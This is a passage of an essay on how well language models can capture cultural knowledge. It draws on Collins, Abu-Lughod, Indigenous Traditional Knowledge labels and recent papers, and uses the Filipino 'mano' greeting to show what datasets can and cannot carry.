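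Collins has also answered the complaint that models improve faster than critics can publish. A reviewer told him his 2024 paper was already outdated because a newer ChatGPT no longer made up the book titles he had reported. He replied that outsiders learn little from better performance unless someone explains how the developers achieved it. His reply is reasonable for someone who wants to understand intelligence, but a visitor who wants to avoid insulting a host mainly needs to know how often the advice is right.

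*More problems of large language models* (June 2026) sorts the failures of these systems into 13 kinds but traces them to one main cause, the sources of their information. If so, better sources might fix more of the failures than we would expect if culture could never be put into data.

### The trouble with describing "a culture"

Even if a dataset captured how people in a community behave, the anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod would object to treating it as a description of their culture. In *Escribir contra la cultura*, a Spanish translation of her essay "Writing Against Culture", she argues that such descriptions make people look alike, consistent and unchanging. Anthropologists' generalisations about a group tend to leave out its members' doubts, quarrels and changes of circumstance.

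The description also separates "them" from "us". Abu-Lughod calls culture "the essential tool for making other" (quoted in Sheedy 2023, *Lila Abu-Lughod*). She thinks the idea of culture can work much as race once did. Its advantage is that it treats differences as learned, but it can still make them look fixed.

Her alternative is to write about particular people. She would describe one man and his three wives in an Egyptian Bedouin community, with their memories, arguments and reasons, rather than report that a people practises polygamy. In her fieldwork among Bedouin, she found that the same people spoke of honour and modesty in some settings and recited poems about vulnerability and attachment in others. A benchmark with one correct answer about how Bedouin express love would have to leave out either the modesty or the poems.

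Many of the existing tests and training sets have this fault, because they assign a single norm to a whole country. But a dataset can store ten conflicting accounts of a greeting as easily as one, along with who gave each account and when. In that respect, it could be closer to what Abu-Lughod wants than an ordinary ethnography, which has to fit into a book.

The difficulty returns when a developer trains a model on those accounts, because training favours whatever is common in the examples. Users also ask for generalisations. If someone asks how Filipinos greet their elders, a useful answer would give the usual custom and mention that families differ. Abu-Lughod also leaves room for general writing, as she hopes that stories of particular people will complement other kinds of anthropology.

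Community control does not remove the problem. Abu-Lughod observes that movements that proudly reclaim a despised identity often keep the rigid division outsiders drew, overlook differences among their members and erase history. A community council could do the same if it approved one version of a greeting as the authentic one for a dataset.

Developers and communities can at least put dates on their material and revise it as customs change, which is easiest when the system uses retrieval. But someone has to keep checking whether the material is still true.

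### Who may tell it, and when

Some knowledge does not belong in a dataset, even though it would fit easily. A sacred story may be only a few hundred words long, but its keepers may restrict who tells it, who hears it and at what time of year.

Traditional Knowledge labels let Indigenous communities attach such conditions to material that is already circulating online. Local Contexts' *TK Labels* explains that the organisation developed the labels with communities in several countries, so that digital systems could carry the rules those communities already had. A museum might display one beside a recording in its online collection. The University of Oregon lists 20 labels in three groups:

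| Group | What the label tells the reader | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Whose material it is | Clan, Family, Multiple Communities |
| Protocol | Which customs govern access to it | Seasonal, Women Restricted, Men Restricted, Secret / Sacred |
| Permission | Which uses the community accepts | Non-Commercial, Community Use Only, Open to Collaboration |

Local Contexts' *TK Seasonal* provides a template that communities can adapt. The template explains that people usually hear or use the material at a particular time of year, in response to seasonal changes. It also draws attention to the relationship between a recording and the setting it came from. So the season is part of the teaching, and a transcript that omits it is incomplete even if every word is correct.

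According to Local Contexts' *About the Labels*, communities can also label datasets. However, the labels provide information and do not restrict access. A program that collects text from the web may copy a story without its label. If a developer then trains a model on the story, the model may repeat it to anyone at any time of year.

A system that looks up documents could do better, for example by withholding a winter story until winter or by referring the user to the community. But it would still have trouble confirming that a user was a woman, an initiate or a member of the right clan, so the only dependable way to protect secret material is to leave it out of the data.

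Collins classes secrets as relational tacit knowledge, which is tacit "for no deep reason", because their keepers could reveal them. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, argues that this supposedly less interesting kind deserves attention because it shows how ambiguous the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge is. This matters in practice because a developer who asked only what people could write down would consider a sacred story easy to collect, even though its keepers might be less willing to share it than almost anything else.

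Restricted knowledge also complicates evaluation. A rubric that rewards cultural detail would penalise a model for not describing a closed ceremony, even though the community wants it left out. The African evaluators rightly complained about stories with nothing of their culture in them, but an outsider can't tell whether a detail is missing through neglect or out of respect for the community's wishes. A developer would have to ask the community.

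### Three conditions for a useful answer

Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, accept much of this criticism and ask what developers can still do. They compare culture to a fractal, a shape that stays intricate however closely one looks, so more data will never capture it completely. They also compare a model's version of a culture to a flat map of the globe, which always distorts something. They therefore aim for a model that manages social situations about as well as people do, rather than one that is perfectly fluent.

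They set out three necessary conditions, here applied to a Spanish nurse who is about to start work in a Manila care home and asks how to greet an 80-year-old resident:

1. **A bounded representation.** The model has learned enough about the setting in question, in this case manners between staff and elderly residents. It does not need to represent Filipino culture as a whole.
2. **The capacity for nuanced outputs.** The model can convey formality, respect and what a gesture means, as well as describe the movement.
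3. **Anchoring in the prompt.** The answer fits the situation and purpose that the user has stated or implied. The nurse is a foreigner and a professional, so advice meant for a grandchild may not suit.

A model could explain *mano* thoroughly and well, yet still answer as if the nurse were a member of the family. Models that recognise a user as French but give temperatures in Fahrenheit fail in the same way.

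Orlowski and colleagues conclude that cultural alignment has meaning only within a single exchange, where the user decides what the answer means, and is not a property of the model. They therefore consider general benchmarks insufficient and recommend studying real conversations with ethnographic methods.

The conclusion goes a little too far, because suitability can be measured even if every exchange is different. Insurers compare drivers even though every car journey is different. Similarly, a care home could collect a hundred exchanges between nurses and a chatbot, ask residents and staff to judge them, and report how many were suitable. But the conditions are a good reason not to assume that the same score would hold for a school or a law firm.

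Orlowski and colleagues report no experiment and don't specify how much knowledge is enough for a given setting. For now, the conditions are most useful for diagnosing wrong answers. A developer can check whether the model lacked the knowledge, couldn't express it or misread the situation, since each fault needs a different repair.

### When respect becomes a score

Training adjusts a model towards higher scores. Schmer-Galunder (2026) argues in *Culture in the Code* that values make poor targets for this, because many of them require the right amount of something, not the most. Courage, for example, does not mean taking as many risks as possible. By the same reasoning, a model rewarded for every sign of deference could become so fawning that an elder would take it for mockery instead of respect.

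A rubric can penalise excess as well as rudeness, which answers part of the objection. The raters would still have to decide where excess begins, and elders differ on that.

Schmer-Galunder also borrows an example from the anthropologist Marcel Mauss. In many societies a gift creates an obligation to give something back, but reciprocating immediately would turn the exchange into a transaction. A dataset could record that people wait, roughly how long, and why. A model trained on it could advise someone when to give something in return, but would have no such obligation itself.

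Elsewhere in the paper, Schmer-Galunder writes that a chatbot can produce the words "I love you" when no one is there to love. This relies on a claim about machine minds that the paper makes with little argument, but the point about obligation does not need that claim. Even a conscious chatbot would owe a grandmother nothing unless they had a relationship in which she could hold it to its word. At present, if its advice offends her, she will blame the person who followed it or the company that made it.

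### Sorting one greeting

*Mano* shows how these limits fall within a single practice.

| Part of the greeting | What a dataset could carry | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The movement and the words | Videos, and the phrase *mano po*, in which *po* marks respect | Some of the feel of doing it gently and without hurry |
| Whom to greet this way | Rules that people state, and examples from many families | The habits of families that nobody asked |
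| When to change or skip it | Novels, films and complaints about people who got it wrong | Situations that nobody has recorded |
| What it means | Explanations from elders and grandchildren | What they can't explain or prefer to keep private |
| Being the grandchild | Accounts of what it is like | The relationship itself |

The movement and the words are the easiest parts to put into data, and they are enough for some purposes. An illustrator needs to draw the gesture correctly, and a tourist mainly needs to recognise an outstretched hand. Neither has to understand the gesture as a Filipino would.

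Knowing when to change the greeting is harder. An aunt in her forties might take the gesture as affection or as a hint that she is getting old. Her nephew would judge from what he knows of her. A model might learn from fiction and online complaints that aunts can be sensitive about this, since people often write about customs when someone has broken them. It could then warn a user about the risk, but the user would still need to know the aunt to decide which greeting to use.

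Some customs are missing from a dataset because they don't exist yet. When Covid arrived, taking an elderly person's hand could endanger them. A model trained on earlier text might have worked out from facts about infection that touching was unwise, but that text could not have shown it how to greet someone respectfully from two metres away, because families had not yet settled that. There was no new custom to record until, say, a grandchild had tried a bow or a wave and the grandmother had accepted it.
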